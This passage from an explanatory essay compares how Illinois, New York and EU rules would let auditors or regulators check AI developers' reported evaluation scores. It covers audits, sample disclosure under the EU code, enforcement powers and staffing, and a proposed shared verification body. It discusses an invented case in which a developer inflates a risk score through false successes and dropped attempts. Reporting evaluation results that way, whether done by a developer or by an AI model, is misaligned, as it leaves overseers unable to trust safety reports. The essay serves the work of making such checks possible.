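Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the auditor must assess whether a large developer complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls for compliance. This audit is closer to a completeness check than to a re-run. An auditor could confirm that a developer had carried out the risk assessments it promised and published summaries of the results without learning whether 62.0% was the right number.

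The law could still help a checker. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need and forbids developers from tying auditors' pay to the result. It also requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a framework promised that an outsider would recompute the developer's risk-related scores, an auditor would have to check whether that had happened. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the signed law requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments to make claims about models easier to verify, but a summary would give a checker much less information than a log.

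The earlier text also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Dropping 80 attempts would probably fall under the exception the first time, but it would be harder to defend after a checker had pointed it out.

New York's law is weaker in this respect. Neither New York nor California requires independent audits (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Enforcement in New York begins on 1 January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). The office might one day ask for evaluation packages, but it is unclear whether its powers extend that far.

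The EU code comes closest to what a data editor asks for. It is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. Signatories commit to making their evaluations of the most serious risks reproducible. They can show this by having a third party successfully re-run the evaluations, by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation, or by using public tools and standards. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. These evaluators test the model but need not repeat the developer's tests.

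Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented example, where 62 of the 2,000 graded attempts were false successes, five random attempts would include a false success only about 15% of the time, while 200 would almost certainly include at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it could carry out the second level of check. Signatories must add a dated list of changes when they update a report on a model, but the full report goes to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary.

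Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

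These powers are far greater than a data editor's, so they are less suited to routine use. A data editor can delay a paper by a few weeks over a missing file without causing a scandal, but no regulator is going to recall a model because its score was 2.4 points too high. The evaluation unit also has only 36 staff, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 developers, so the unit could recompute many scores from logs but could not re-run every test.

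Private auditors could supply more staff, but the developer chooses and pays them, whereas an economist can't choose her data editor. Buyers such as government departments and banks can simply refuse to consider any score that comes without a package. But buyers mainly want to know how a model will perform in their own work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives the example of a company that uses one model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, where only the screening may need an outside evaluation. A bank that tests its own system has little reason to pay for checks on a general benchmark.

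A shared body funded by many developers and buyers would suit the routine work better, because it could apply one rule for dropped attempts to every company and would not depend on any single client. Like the French agency cascad, though, it could only report what it found, and somebody else would have to make developers cooperate. Benchmark owners could help by refusing to list a score until the body had received the package. Regulators could require developers to deposit the package for tests of dangerous abilities, where a wrong number matters most.

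Such a check need not delay a launch for long. A reviewer can recompute a score from good records in an hour or less, so the shared body could do this before the report comes out. Re-grading might take days and a partial re-run weeks, so the developer could publish the score marked as provisional until those checks are finished.
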